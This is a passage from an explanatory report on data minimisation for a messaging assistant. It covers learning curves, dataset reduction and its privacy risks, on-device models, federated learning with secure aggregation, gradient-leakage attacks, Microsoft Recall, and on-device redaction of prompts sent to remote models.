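| Labelled messages | Error | Saved by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.58% | – |
| 10,000 | 8.50% | 1.08 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 8.16% | 0.34 percentage points |
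| 1,000,000 | 8.05% | 0.11 percentage points |

If the team requires each tenfold increase in data to cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point, it stops at 10,000 messages, because collecting another 90,000 would prevent only three or four mistakes per thousand.

The team still has to choose the half-point threshold. A lower threshold might be reasonable if the model missed requests to call a doctor, and a higher one if it only missed invitations to lunch. The stopping point also depends on how often the team checks. If it applied the rule continuously instead of at each power of ten, it would stop at about 4,700 messages, because beyond that a tenfold increase improves the result by less than half a point. The rule also doesn't weigh the loss of privacy, so 90,000 shopping lists count the same as 90,000 messages about illness.

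Measurement error is another difficulty. With 2,000 test messages, the standard error of an 8.5% error rate is about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference the team wants to detect. Fitting a curve through many measurements helps. A larger test set also helps, but the test messages are personal data too.

In practice, people often settle these questions by discussion. One privacy professional interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) said that staff can pass such trade-offs up to senior managers. A learning curve would give managers figures to discuss, but they would still have to set the threshold.

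### The first experiments

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure how much data a system needs by testing how well it performs with less. The researchers gave a recommendation system the full rating histories of 70% of about 2,500 people, each of whom had rated at least 45 films. For the other 30%, they withheld most of each person's ratings and tested how well the system predicted some it had not been given. When they withheld 90% of these people's data, leaving seven ratings each, the typical prediction error of one common algorithm rose only from 0.818 to 0.843, for ratings on a scale from 0.5 to 5. An algorithm that matches users with similar tastes lost about four times as much accuracy.

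These losses look small partly because most people give films similar scores. Ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 made up 61% of the total, so a system can have a fairly low error without knowing much about anyone. The other users' full histories also helped keep the error low.

*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use the learning curve to decide when to stop collecting data. A company collects data in small batches, refits the curve after each one, and stops once the slope falls below a threshold. The researchers fitted separate curves to three phases of collection. At first there is too little data for the model to work well, then the error falls steadily, and finally more data brings almost no improvement.

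Separating the phases made the stopping point much more accurate. In one test on ratings of local businesses, the ideal stopping point, calculated from the whole curve, was 41% of the available ratings. The three-phase method stopped at 42%. A method that used a single power law plus a constant stopped at 53%, and one that used another simpler curve stopped at 61%. The formula for the message-flagging model is also a single power law plus a constant, so a team that used such a formula to predict the value of more messages might collect too many.

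Staab and colleagues tested coarser values on US census records, using a model that predicts whether someone has a job. Their method builds a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions such as "older than 63?". Like an ordinary decision-tree method, it selects questions that separate people with jobs from people without, but it also avoids questions whose answers reveal other personal attributes. The cut-offs in the tree become the boundaries of the coarse values.

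The original records had 16 attributes with 196 possible values in total. The method reduced these to 34, and the model's error rate rose by only one percentage point. Everyone aged 20 to 63 went into a single group, and ten attributes, including race and ancestry, proved unnecessary. An attacker who tried to recover the original values from the coarse ones was wrong 23% of the time, close to the 27.5% error rate from always guessing the most common value.

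An attacker could still single some people out. With slightly different settings, 44 of the 223,531 people each had a combination of coarse values that no one else shared. The method works on tables, and the researchers left text to future work. Replacing an age with an age band is easy, but it is much less clear how to make a message such as "The biopsy is on Thursday, please don't tell Mum" coarser.

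### When a smaller dataset is no safer

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, asked whether cutting a dataset as far as accuracy allows also protects the people in it. They treated the dataset as a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, and let an algorithm remove individual cells. A "minimisation matrix", B, records the decision for every cell. For three bank customers it might look like this:

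| Customer | Age | Job | Balance | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | keep | remove | keep | remove |
| B | remove | keep | keep | remove |
| C | keep | remove | remove | keep |

The aim is to keep as few cells as possible without making the model much worse:

minimise the number of kept cells in B, subject to J(θ_min) − J(θ_full) ≤ α

θ_full denotes the weights of a model trained on the complete table, and θ_min denotes the weights of a model trained only on the kept cells. J is the average loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, and the researchers compute it for both models on the complete table. Someone has to choose the permitted loss, α, which serves the same purpose as the half point in the stopping rule.

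Solving this problem exactly is impractical because each candidate matrix requires training a new model, and even the table of three customers, with 12 cells, has 4,096 possible matrices. Ganesh and colleagues instead fixed the number of cells to keep and searched for the matrix that gave the best model. They tried three simple methods: dropping whole attributes, dropping random people and dropping random cells. They also tried three optimisation algorithms, of which an evolutionary algorithm cut the bank data furthest. It starts with random matrices, alters and combines them, trains a model for each, and keeps the best for the next round.

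The two main datasets contained records of 11,162 customers in a bank's telemarketing campaign and 1,797 images of handwritten digits. The researchers used a quarter of each for training, so the algorithms cut down the data for about 2,800 customers and 450 images. They treated half of each dataset as public and used it to test the models and estimate missing values.

The evolutionary algorithm cut the bank data to 18.75% of their original size with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop. But when the researchers ran it five times with a target of removing 75% of the cells, it kept different cells each time. The largest overlap between any two runs was 25.5%. If that figure means the share of one run's cells that another run also kept, it is about what two random selections would have in common. A bank would therefore struggle to show that it needs any particular cell, even though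 it could show that it needs only a quarter of them.

The researchers then attacked the reduced datasets as a thief might after a breach. In the re-identification attack, the thief has someone's record from another source and ranks the stolen records by how well they match it. The risk score averages 1/rank over everyone, so a correct match in first place scores 1 and one in tenth place scores 0.1. For most of the algorithms, the score for the digits stayed close to 1 even when only about 20% of the data remained.

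The score stayed high because each image has many attributes, and a few of them are often enough to tell it apart from the others. Five independent attributes with ten equally common values each allow 100,000 combinations, far more than the 450 images in the training set. Dropping whole attributes did little to reduce this risk in either dataset. Removing people from the data worked better, because a thief can't find someone whose records aren't in it.

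The test was severe because the imaginary thief already had each person's complete original record. Finding the match would reveal little beyond the person's presence in the dataset and the record's label. A real thief would usually know less and make more mistakes. Pictures of digits are also a poor substitute for personal data. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a dataset's size is a bad measure of its safety, but weak evidence of how much harm a particular breach would do.

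### Reconstruction from correlated attributes

In the other main attack, the thief tries to fill in the missing cells. This is possible because attributes are related. If x is a removed attribute, y a kept one, and the two follow a joint normal distribution, the best estimate of x is:

estimate of x = mean of x + r × (sd of x / sd of y) × (y − mean of y)

r is the correlation between the attributes, and sd is the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. The remaining error has a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of x.

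Suppose a bank deletes its customers' ages but keeps the number of years since their first job. The average age is 40 and the average time since the first job is 20 years, both with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the correlation between them is 0.9. For a customer who started work 35 years ago, a thief with the remaining data would estimate an age of 40 + 0.9 × 15 = 53.5, with a standard deviation of about 5 years. Without the work history, the best estimate would be 40, with a standard deviation of 12 years, so deleting the ages protects this customer much less if the bank keeps the work history.

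Ganesh and colleagues used the same principle with all the kept attributes at once, taking the averages and correlations from the public half of the data. Reconstruction risk remained significant even in their smallest datasets. The digits were easier to protect against reconstruction than the bank records, but re-identification was the greater problem for them. A method that lowers one risk can therefore leave the other high.

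Correlations between people's records create a similar problem. If a user deletes a conversation about a family holiday, their sister's copy may still show where everyone went. *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (2026) points out that standard differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a published result, does not cover correlated datasets. Earlier redaction methods could achieve perfect privacy by processing a whole dataset in sequence. The paper studies methods that process records in parallel, which saves memory and computation but gives a weaker privacy guarantee.

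### Including privacy in the measurement

Ganesh and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They gave each attribute a privacy score, V, between 0 and 1, and combined it with the algorithm's original decision:

C = B + βV

B is 1 if the algorithm marked a cell to keep and 0 if it marked the cell for removal, and β sets the weight given to privacy. The team then removes the cells with the lowest C. Low scores go to attributes with many different values, such as telephone numbers, when the aim is to prevent re-identification, and to attributes that correlate strongly with others when the aim is to prevent reconstruction.

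With β = 1.5, the risk of re-identifying the digits fell by more than half at the same accuracy. This weight is large enough for privacy to override the algorithm's original decision. If the algorithm would originally have kept a telephone number with V = 0 and removed a gender with V = 1, the telephone number now scores 1 and the gender 1.5, so the algorithm removes the telephone number first. One weakness is that the score measures how distinctive an attribute is, but not how sensitive it is.

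The scores helped less against reconstruction attacks, and raising β to 3 gave a worse balance than 1.5. The scores improved the results for the bank data but not for a set of US employment records. The researchers suspect that a more careful search for β would have helped with the employment records. A company would have to run both that search and the attacks on its own data.

Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, measured privacy alongside detection performance. They varied how many frames of surveillance video they gave to software that detects unusual events, and how much each frame showed, for instance by blurring it or removing the background. For each setting, they measured how well the software detected those events. They also trained a second model to infer private attributes, such as gender and skin tone, from the reduced video. They then discarded any setting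 that another setting matched or beat on every measure.

The assistant's maker could do the same with summaries. The figures in this example are invented:

| Setting | Summaries that miss a request | Users whose health condition an attacker guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 earlier messages, real names | 4% | 60% |
| 10 earlier messages, real names | 4% | 45% |
| 10 earlier messages, labels such as "family" | 5% | 35% |

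The team can rule out using 50 messages, since ten give equally good summaries and reveal less. To choose between names and labels, the team must judge whether missing one more request in a hundred is worth ten fewer correct guesses. One selection rule that Aslam and colleagues propose is to set a limit on leakage and choose the most accurate setting below it. With a limit of 40%, the team would use labels.

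The reliability of such a measurement depends on the quality of the simulated attack. Aslam and colleagues tested detection on surveillance footage of pedestrians but trained and tested the privacy attack on a separate collection of 515 video clips, so the attack's success may not predict what someone could learn from the surveillance footage. In their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) note more generally that nobody knows how close a simulated attack comes to the best possible one. They also found no standard procedure or dataset for evaluating minimisation methods, so a company can choose a test that its product passes.

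The survey also describes how a smaller training set can increase risk. If a developer does the same amount of training on fewer records, the training uses each record more often and the model is more likely to memorise it. A million training steps that each use one message will use each of 100,000 messages ten times, but each of 10,000 messages a hundred times. The team that stopped at 10,000 should therefore train for fewer steps and check whether anyone can extract messages from the model. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly warns that having too few examples, or too many attributes, can lead a model to memorise particular people instead of learning general patterns.

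### Who bears the loss of accuracy

Average error can hide a poor result for a minority. Suppose one message in ten is in a regional dialect, the model learns nothing about the dialect from the other messages, and its error on each group follows the curve given earlier. If it is trained on 10,000 messages, 9,000 are standard and 1,000 are in dialect, so its error is 8.5% on standard messages and 9.6% on dialect ones. The average is 8.6%, close to the error on standard messages alone.

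The team needs 10,000 dialect messages to bring the dialect error down to 8.5%. If it keeps collecting at random, it must gather 100,000 messages in total, which would violate the stopping rule. If it collects only dialect messages, it needs 9,000 more. Dialect speakers must then either accept a worse product or give up more data per person than everyone else.

Biega and colleagues anticipated this problem. They found it much harder to keep performance close to its original level for every user than on average. Some people's recommendations became considerably worse while the average barely changed. The researchers could not easily predict which users would be affected, because how many films a user had rated, how varied those films were and how similar the user was to others explained little of the difference in most of their tests. They thought it plausible that members of minorities would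 have to provide more data to get recommendations of the same quality.

Shanmugam and colleagues found that predictions became worse for about 20% of users as the system collected more data, partly because the additional data were not representative, although small test samples also made the individual results noisy. Methods that choose the most informative items to request next reached the same accuracy with less data overall, but took a large share of it from a few people. The researchers recommended random collection instead, which spreads the burden more evenly.

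Shrinking an existing dataset can also shift the risk onto minorities. Ganesh and colleagues point out that a minimisation algorithm tends to remove records that resemble the majority, because those records repeat one another. The unusual records stay, so the people they describe remain exposed to a breach.

A team can guard against unequal results by drawing a separate curve for each group it has reason to worry about and applying the threshold to the group with the worst result. The test messages for these curves can come from paid contributors.

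### Collecting data to find out that they were unnecessary

Most of these methods are somewhat circular, because a company has to collect data and train a model with and without them to learn that it did not need them. Ganesh and colleagues assume that the company already holds the complete table. They found that a bank could do without 81% of its data. The bank could delete the surplus, but its customers would already have supplied it.

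In their 2025 survey, Staab and colleagues sort methods by whether they act before or after data leave the person. Choosing the most useful attributes usually requires collecting all of them first, and choosing the most useful records requires collecting every record. Selection methods like these can limit the damage from a later theft, but they don't protect people from the company that collects the data.

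One way to measure how much data a model needs is to run a small pilot. In their census experiments, Staab and colleagues needed full details for only 3% of the data to find coarse values that worked almost as well, and everyone else could then give coarse answers from the start. They argue that a company can protect a small, temporary dataset more strictly than a live service, for instance with outside audits and guaranteed deletion. The assistant's maker could recruit volunteers, measure the error at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 messages, and estimate how much more data would help before asking anyone else for it. The ICO warns that data scientists may collect as much as they can by default. With a pilot, they have to justify each increase.

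Volunteers in a pilot may write differently from other users, and the early part of a learning curve doesn't reliably show where it will flatten. Shanmugam and colleagues got less reliable stopping points from their smaller datasets. They also found that methods for choosing the most informative data worked less well when the initial data covered only some of the users. A company therefore has to recruit a varied group of volunteers and repeat the test when its users change.

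Public data can replace some of the private data. *Small Data Explainer* (2025) recommends checking whether related sources, prior knowledge or pre-trained models can make up for missing information, and stating how much uncertainty remains. The assistant's maker can start from a general language model, which can already recognise requests, and may then need far fewer labelled messages. But public data can also help attackers. In the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, an attacker could use the same statistics that filled gaps in the model's data to fill those gaps too.

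Synthetic data are another alternative, but their value depends on how the company produces them. The company usually trains a generator on real records and uses its output, so it must still collect real records first. Staab and colleagues note in their survey that this method alone offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and that the generator may memorise some of the records, especially when there are few. Synthetic data can therefore be least safe when a company has collected little.

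The assistant's maker can avoid this problem by using an existing language model to generate messages, without showing it any from users. The maker could train the message-flagging model on 10,000 of these messages and test it on real ones from volunteers. If the error rate were within half a percentage point of the 8.5% expected from training on real messages, the maker would have little reason to train on its users' messages.

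## Running and training models on the user's device

Even a model trained entirely on invented messages has to process real ones when people use it. If it runs on the phone, it can summarise a message like "The biopsy is on Thursday, please don't tell Mum" without sending the text to anyone. How well it works depends on how much memory the phone has, how fast the processor can read that memory, the battery, and how hot the phone gets.

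### Memory, speed and heat

The phone has to hold the model's weights in working memory, and the space they need is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Storing 3 billion weights at 4 bits each takes 1.5 GB, and storing 70 billion takes 35 GB. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares models small enough for phones, and the largest model used 6.9 GB. That leaves limited room on a 12 GB phone for the operating system and other apps.

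The text the model is working on also needs memory. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the software stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, these take about 29 kB per token at 16 bits per number. A text of 2,048 tokens needs only 59 MB, but the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens needs 0.94 GB, more than its weights at 4 bits. An assistant that reads ten earlier messages instead of fifty is therefore easier to run locally.

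Speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the processor has to read nearly all the weights, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A phone that reads 60 GB per second can therefore produce at most 40 tokens per second with the 1.5 GB model. With the 35 GB model, it would produce fewer than two, even if the weights fitted in memory. The phone processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer because it can process many prompt tokens in one pass through the weights.

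Phones fall well short of this maximum, especially once they warm up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had phones write the same long essay 20 times with a one-second pause between attempts. They used the Qwen model at 4 bits, for which the formula gives a maximum of 80 tokens a second at 60 GB per second. An iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40 tokens a second and slowed to 24 as it heated up. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10, with its screen off and its settings adjusted to limit heat.

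The assistant would run for shorter periods at a time. The iPhone used 5% of its battery to generate 20 essays of 819 tokens each. Sixty summaries of 80 tokens each would total about as many tokens as six essays, so generating them would use about 1.5% of the battery, plus the energy needed to read the messages.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EnerInfer*, found that a phone used over 38% more power when it polished a text itself than when a server did it. They could avoid much of this increase by slowing the phone's memory and AI processor. This cut the power those two components used by 44%, and the phone still wrote more than 10 tokens a second, about twice as fast as people read.

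### Quantisation

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per weight, which would make the 3-billion-weight model 6 GB. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software splits the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. If the scale is 0.02 and a weight is 0.137, the software divides 0.137 by 0.02, gets 6.85 and stores 7. When the model runs, the phone multiplies 7 by 0.02 and uses 0.14.

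An error of 0.003 in one weight hardly matters, but errors across billions of weights can make the model's answers worse, particularly below 4 bits per weight. The scales also take up space. If every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, a 4-bit model needs 4.5 bits per weight, or about 1.7 GB instead of 1.5 GB.

Rounding a model's weights to save memory can make the model less accurate. Developers can limit this loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adjust to it. Apple (2025) used this method, called quantisation-aware training, to store a model of about 3 billion weights at 2 bits each, or roughly 0.75 GB.

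In June 2026, Apple announced a 20-billion-weight model for its most capable devices. The device keeps the full model in flash storage, which is plentiful but slow, and loads into working memory only the 1 to 4 billion weights that a request needs. Flash is too slow to supply different weights for every token, so the software selects the weights at the start of a prompt and changes the selection only periodically.

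### What phones and laptops can run

Artificial Analysis scored 41 compressed models in August 2026, and 33 of them ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Two shared the highest score, 63, on tests of following instructions, using tools, recalling facts and reasoning. One, LFM2.5-2.6B, took 8 seconds to read 1,024 tokens and write 256, and used 2.3 GB of memory. The other, Nanbeige4.2-3B, took 21 seconds and used 4 GB. Liquid AI, which makes LFM2.5-2.6B, ran the speed tests, although Artificial Analysis independently validated its method.

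The ranking changed when each answer had to be finished within a minute. Nanbeige4.2-3B's score fell from 63 to 18 because it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and at 14 tokens a second it rarely finished in time. A phone assistant should use a model that answers briefly, even if a slower one scores better without a time limit.

The next table compares local models with larger ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests into one estimate of general ability. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* and *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, and from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Every model except the one in the last row is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it.

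| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Where it could run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 1.9 GB | A recent phone | 242 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 3.5 GB | A phone with plenty of memory | 263 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 16.5 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory | 306 |
| Amazon Ergo | About 550 GB | A server | 323 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not public | Remote servers only | 368 |

Models that run on a phone are far less capable than the best remote model, and compressing them to 4 bits may widen the gap. A laptop can run models that come much closer, but it runs them slowly. If it reads 120 GB per second from memory, it can produce at most seven tokens a second with the 33-billion-weight model. Long reasoning makes the wait longer, but switching it off lowers Qwen3.8 27B's score from 303 at its highest reasoning setting to 262.

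Open models small enough to run on a phone may be further behind the best models than the few months reported for open models in general. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier, but the comparison covers models of any size. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that models small enough for one high-end gaming graphics card trailed the best by 6 to 12 months. Its data end in August 2025, and it warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* supports that warning, putting the lag of open models at 8 to 10 months on tests with unpublished questions, against 4 to 6 months on public ones.

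None of these tests measures how often a summary leaves out a request. The assistant's maker has to measure that itself, with the compressed model on the phones its users own.

### Discarding raw data at the source

A device can also reduce what it keeps by extracting a few facts from raw data and deleting the rest. Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring*, built a camera system that does this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. One model detects people and objects in each frame, and the software immediately discards the pixels. If something has changed since the previous frame, the software records the time, the type of event and a label such as "backpack". A language model on the same computer turns this record into a sentence or two for a security operator, and only this text leaves the device.

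The language model needs 3.7 GB of memory and takes about 43 seconds to write an alert. Monitoring continues while it writes, but the queue holds only two events, so the system can miss some on a busy day. The researchers suggest fixed text templates for applications that need alerts within a second. Templates would also avoid the embellishments that the language model occasionally adds.

Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues argue that the system cannot transmit pixels because none remain when it writes the alert. This protects faces well, but the alerts can still be personal data. A 2 a.m. alert reading "One individual has entered" could identify someone if the camera covers the door of a one-tenant flat. The system also keeps a local log of its alerts. The assistant could similarly turn voice notes into text on the phone and delete its working copy of the audio, but the text would still mention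 the biopsy.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, devices train a shared model without uploading the examples they train it on. Suppose the maker wants to improve its small message-flagging model using corrections that users make on their phones. A round of training would go as follows:

1. The server selects some of the phones that are charging, connected to Wi-Fi and idle, and sends them the current model.
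2. Each phone trains the model on its own examples.
3. Each phone sends back an update, which lists how much each weight changed.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more influence to phones with more examples.
5. The server adds the average to the model and starts another round.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google described this method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). In symbols, if phone k has nₖ examples out of a total of n:

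new weights = old weights + Σ (nₖ/n) × updateₖ

If one phone has 100 examples and raises a weight by 0.02, while another has 300 and lowers it by 0.01, the average change is (100 × 0.02 − 300 × 0.01) ÷ 400 = −0.0025.

Training needs far more memory than inference. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 3 billion weights would need 48 GB of memory. Each update would be 6 GB at 16 bits per weight. A phone could instead freeze the main model and train a small add-on. If the add-on had 10 million weights, each update would be 20 MB.

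With federated learning, the maker doesn't collect messages in a central store, but the trained model can still memorise some of them. Faults are also harder to investigate, because engineers can't look at the examples that caused them.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute the average. Secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without revealing any one phone's update. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the sum.

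Suppose three phones have updates of 5, 2 and −1 for one weight. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 17, and the second and third share 8.

| Phone | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 + 40 + 17 | 62 |
| Second | 2 − 40 + 8 | −30 |
| Third | −1 − 17 − 8 | −26 |
| Total | | 6 |

The true updates also add up to 6. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large number, which makes each masked value look completely random.

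If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google solved this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) by having each phone share pieces of its secrets with the others. If enough phones stay connected, they can together remove the leftover masks. With about a thousand phones and a million weights, the method needed 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unmasked. This overhead is modest, so it is a weak reason for letting the server see individual updates.

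However, secure aggregation assumes that most of the other phones are real. A server that secretly controls every phone but one can subtract the updates it already knows from the total and recover the last one. Hiding the updates also makes it harder for an honest server to notice when someone submits false ones to sabotage the model.

### What updates reveal

Updates can reveal the training data because the gradient depends directly on the input. In a simple layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs x plus a constant called the bias. For any output whose bias gradient isn't zero:

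x = gradient of the error for that output's weights ÷ gradient for its bias

An observer can recover a single example exactly by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient. If the weight gradients are 0.6 and −0.2 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the inputs were 3 and −1. If the phone averages the gradients of several examples, the same division gives a mixture of their inputs.

Text can also leak through the table of weights where a language model first looks up each token. If the model uses that table only for input, a training step changes only the rows for tokens that occurred in the text. An update that changes the rows for "biopsy", "Thursday" and "Mum" reveals a lot about the text, even if nobody works out the order of the words.

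Attackers can often recover word order as well. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues reconstructed whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from the gradients of language models. The attacker was a server that followed the protocol but examined what it received. This is strong evidence against treating a raw update as anonymous, though the attack only works if the server sees a suitable gradient with little or no noise. Attacks generally become harder when a phone takes many training steps before it reports, or when secure aggregation lets the server see only a sum. If 1,000 phones each train on 50 messages, that sum combines the effects of 50,000 messages.

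A dishonest server can undo some of this protection. In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues had the server send out a model slightly altered with an extra layer that sorted inputs into many narrow bins. When only one example fell into a bin, the server could extract it from the combined update. Secure aggregation alone doesn't prevent this, because the server needs only the combined update to recover the data.

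The maker therefore needs several defences. It can require many participants in each round and build the app to reject any model with an unexpected structure. The phone can also limit the size of its update and add random noise, which gives differential privacy if the maker calibrates the noise properly. Noise makes the model less accurate, so companies have an incentive to add too little. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) says that many large deployments ended up with settings that provide little if any meaningful privacy.

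### Microsoft Recall and the risks that remain

Data that never leave the device can still be badly exposed, as Microsoft's Recall shows. Recall, announced in May 2024 for new Windows laptops, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text locally and lets the user search everything they have seen. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that a preview version stored this text in an unencrypted database. Malware running under the user's account could have copied months of activity at once, and another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the stored data.

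Microsoft postponed the launch and redesigned the feature. The version it released in April 2025 is off until the user turns it on. It encrypts the pictures, requires a face scan, fingerprint or PIN to open them, and processes them in an isolated part of memory. A filter is meant to skip passwords and card numbers, but it missed some when Tom's Hardware tested a preview.

The redesign made stolen laptops and simple malware much less dangerous, but Recall still has to show its results to the user. In 2026 Hagenah released a second tool, which waits for the user to unlock Recall and then takes the data from the less protected program that displays it. Microsoft replied that this did not breach a security boundary, since a program running as the user can already see much of what the user sees. Even if that is correct, such a program can usually see only what is on the screen now, while Recall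 also gives it access to a record of what was on the screen before.

Recall also affects people who never turned it on. If a user opens the message about the biopsy, the laptop may store a screenshot of it even if the friend set the message to disappear. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, using a feature intended to protect copyrighted video. This protects the friend only if the user leaves the setting on.

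The phone assistant would have similar weaknesses. A saved summary could outlast a message the sender deleted, and a crash report could contain part of a draft. If the phone backs up the assistant's files or synchronises them with a tablet, text the assistant processed locally can still end up on a server. The assistant should keep summaries only in memory where possible, exclude its files from backups, and delete a summary when the original message is deleted.

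The user also has to trust the maker's future updates. An app that processes everything locally can start uploading messages after an update, and most users install updates automatically. The maker could reduce this risk by running the model in a component without network access, which would at least make such a change easier to notice.

### Which functions can stay on the phone

The assistant's main functions involve short texts and short answers, which suit a small model. A reasonable starting point would be:

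| Function | Where to run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag messages that contain a request | Phone | A small specialised model can do it |
| Summarise a short conversation | Phone | It needs few earlier messages and produces little text |
| Draft a routine reply | Phone | The calendar and tone setting are already there |
| Summarise hundreds of group messages | Phone while charging, or a remote model if the user asks | The text needs more time and memory |
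| Draft a long or delicate reply | Remote model if the user asks | A stronger model may write a noticeably better one |
| Learn from rejected drafts | Phone, if at all | Federated training needs consent, secure aggregation and noise |

The maker should test this division against the targets it set when deciding what data the product needs. Suppose it accepts summaries that miss up to 5% of requests. If the phone's model misses 4.5% and a remote one misses 3%, the remote model is better, but the product doesn't need it. If the phone's model misses 12%, keeping the message local would protect the friend's privacy but risk the user missing the biopsy appointment.

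Older phones may be too slow or have too little memory to run the model. If the app automatically used a server for them, people who can't afford a new phone would get less privacy. The app could instead show these users only the flagged messages, without a summary, and ask before sending any text to a remote model.

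## Sending less data when a remote model is used

If the phone's own model writes poor drafts, the assistant can send the request to a stronger model on a server. Secure hardware may protect the text once it arrives, but the phone can also reduce what it sends. Its software has to determine whether to send the request, which messages to include, what to remove from them, and whether the provider needs to know who the user is.

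### Choosing what to send

The assistant can try the local model first and contact the server only when the user taps "improve this draft". Suppose the phone writes 40 summaries and drafts a day, and the user asks for better versions of two. The provider then receives two requests instead of 40. Those two will probably be more sensitive than average, because people most want help with awkward or upsetting messages, so the gain in privacy is smaller than the drop in requests suggests.

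For each request, the phone then selects the context. A reply to the message about the biopsy may need one or two earlier messages, which the phone can find by searching the conversation for the same names, dates or topics. The phone only needs to add "free on Thursday morning" from the calendar. A bad selection makes the draft worse. If the phone leaves out a message in which the friend said she didn't want to discuss her health, the remote model may write a reply that asks about it.

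The phone could also send a description of the task instead of the message. It might request "a warm reply to a friend who has a medical test and wants it kept private", then insert the names and the day into the reply locally. The provider would not receive the friend's words. But the local model must interpret the message correctly to describe it, and the phone may be using the remote model because the local one could not do that.

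### Redacting a message on the phone

When the remote model does need the message, a small language model on the user's device can find the personal details and remove them. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, a browser extension for ChatGPT. When the user stops typing, the extension highlights names, addresses, health details and other personal information in the prompt. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder such as NAME1, or have the local model generalise it, so that a street address becomes "near Central Park". The extension keeps a list of the placeholders on the user's computer and puts the original words back into ChatGPT's answer.

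The researchers built one version of the detector with Llama 3 8B, which runs on a good laptop, and another with GPT-4o, which runs only on a server. On 240 sample texts, Llama found 63% of the personal details and GPT-4o found 88%. When either model flagged something, it was right about 94% of the time. But the GPT-4o version had to send the unredacted prompt to OpenAI, so OpenAI received the personal details that the tool was meant to hide from it.

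Twelve ChatGPT users with privacy concerns then tried both versions on an invented prompt and one of their own. They were satisfied with ChatGPT's answer in 84% of attempts. In those attempts they removed or generalised an average of 8.0 details with the GPT-4o version and 4.1 with the Llama version, yet their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference in opinion, but the result suggests that users have trouble noticing what a detector has missed. A tool that misses a third of the details could encourage them to share more.

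Here is how the phone assistant might redact a longer version of the friend's message:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Before | Hi Dan, the biopsy is on Thursday at St Anne's, please don't tell Mum. Could you take my Year 4 class at Hillside that morning and feed the parrot? Priya |
| After | Hi NAME1, the medical appointment is on DAY1 at PLACE1, please don't tell RELATIVE1. Could you take my class at PLACE2 that morning and feed the parrot? NAME2 |

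The remote model can still write "Of course, NAME2, I'll take your class on DAY1 and I won't say a word to RELATIVE1", and the phone can restore the names. But the text still describes a teacher who keeps a parrot and is hiding a medical appointment from a relative. If a town has 600 teachers and one in a hundred keeps a parrot, six teachers fit that part of the description, and probably only one of them took a morning off that week. A colleague would recognise Priya immediately. Software that looks for names and addresses would not normally flag the mention of a parrot.

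### How much can go before answers suffer

Two of Rescriber's designers took part in a later attempt to measure how much of a prompt is unnecessary. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, treated this as an optimisation problem:

maximise the privacy of the redacted prompt, subject to usefulness of the answer ≥ required level

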